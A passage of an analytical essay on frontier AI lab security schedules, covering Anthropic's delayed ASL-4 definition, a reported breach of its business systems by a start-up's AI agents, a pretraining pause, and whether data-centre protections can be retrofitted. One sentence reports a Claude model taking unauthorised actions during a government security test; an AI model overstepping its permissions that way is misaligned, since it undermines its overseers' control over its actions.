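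The change limits what a forecaster can learn from the record, because a project can meet its deadline by narrowing its goal in the final week. It doesn't prove that the original standard was late, since Anthropic may have judged that the old wording was unclear or was never realistic.

In 2023 Anthropic made a related promise, to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and that promise slipped. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the policy in force when Claude Opus 4 came out had no public definition of ASL-4, though the company said it had ruled out that the model needed ASL-4. A late document is a smaller problem than a late building, but long-lead items such as chips and shielded halls need a specification years in advance, so a late definition can delay everything that depends on it.

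In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). The agents reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including pay details and internal messages. Anthropic said that nobody accessed model weights, source code or customers' conversations, and that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it (AiSeek, 2026, *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours*). Anthropic also said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken its rules for outside testers, which Cathedral disputed.

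The intrusion is consistent with a company that protects its weights much better than its office software. It is weak evidence about the security of the weights, because it stopped at the business systems and did not test the inner defences. It is more direct evidence about the security of the company's ideas, some of which are shared in the kind of internal messages that the agents reached.

A month later, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident prompted this delay, whereas Nolan (2026) links a pause of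 several weeks earlier in the year to two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, a Claude model took unauthorised actions during a British government security test.

In six weeks, a company can tighten permissions, add monitoring and move staff, but it can't get a new chip design or a shielded building. Even the SL5 Task Force's six-month target for switching on the top level is about four times as long, and it assumes the company has already spent years preparing. Anthropic raised the requirement after it had planned the training run, so the six weeks don't measure how late the security work was.

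The delay was also long by the industry's standards. Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Nevo argues that companies underinvest in security because of this close competition and because much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. A company's security schedule therefore depends partly on what its competitors do, which an engineering plan can't show.

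### Adding security later or designing it in

A company that already runs a large data centre would prefer to upgrade it. How practical that is depends on the security measure. The table gives a judgement for each, based on the requirements in RAND's report and the draft SL5 standard.

| Measure | Can an owner add it to a running site? | What sets the lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of sensitive actions by two people | Yes | Software and staff |
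| A cap on outbound data | Yes, though researchers must change how they work | Network hardware and new tools |
| Shielded racks | In part | Space, power and cooling around each rack |
| A sealed and shielded building | Only with major rebuilding | Construction |
| Chips that protect their own memory | Only by replacing the chips | The chip maker's design cycle |

Owners replace AI chips every few years, so secure chips can arrive with an ordinary upgrade if the company asked for them early enough. A building lasts much longer and its layout is hard to change, so the case for designing security in from the start is stronger for the building. Thiergart and colleagues say the long-lead measures "cannot be retrofitted on short notice".

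Whether to build in the protections early depends on how likely the company is to need them. In a hypothetical example, designing in the shielding adds four months to construction, while adding it later closes the hall for twelve. If the chance of needing it is above one in three, designing it in takes less time on average. That average understates the benefit, because the company would probably need the protection when its most valuable model was ready and closing the hall would do the most harm.

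As a middle course, Nevo suggests that American agencies study which existing government and commercial sites they could convert. In an emergency, the pilot sites could house a model that is found after training to need protection. They would have room for a few models serving a limited group of users, but not for a company's whole business.

Designing security in is also risky, because the specification isn't finished. The SL5 standard is at version 0.1, and its writers expect significant changes. For a July 2026 workshop, NIST scheduled separate talks on the SL5 standard, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for AI data centres. A company that builds to a draft may have to tear out work, as the American AP1000 builders did. If it waits for the final version, it could miss the 2028–2029 target, because a hall takes two or three years to build.

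The solution is to sort the requirements by how likely they are to change. Sealed walls and clean power supplies follow rules that agencies have used for years, so a company can build them now with little risk. Engineers do not yet know whether they can secure links between distant sites. If they can, a company can use several smaller sites; otherwise it needs one very large site. Choosing between these is one of the first decisions a developer makes and the most expensive to reverse.
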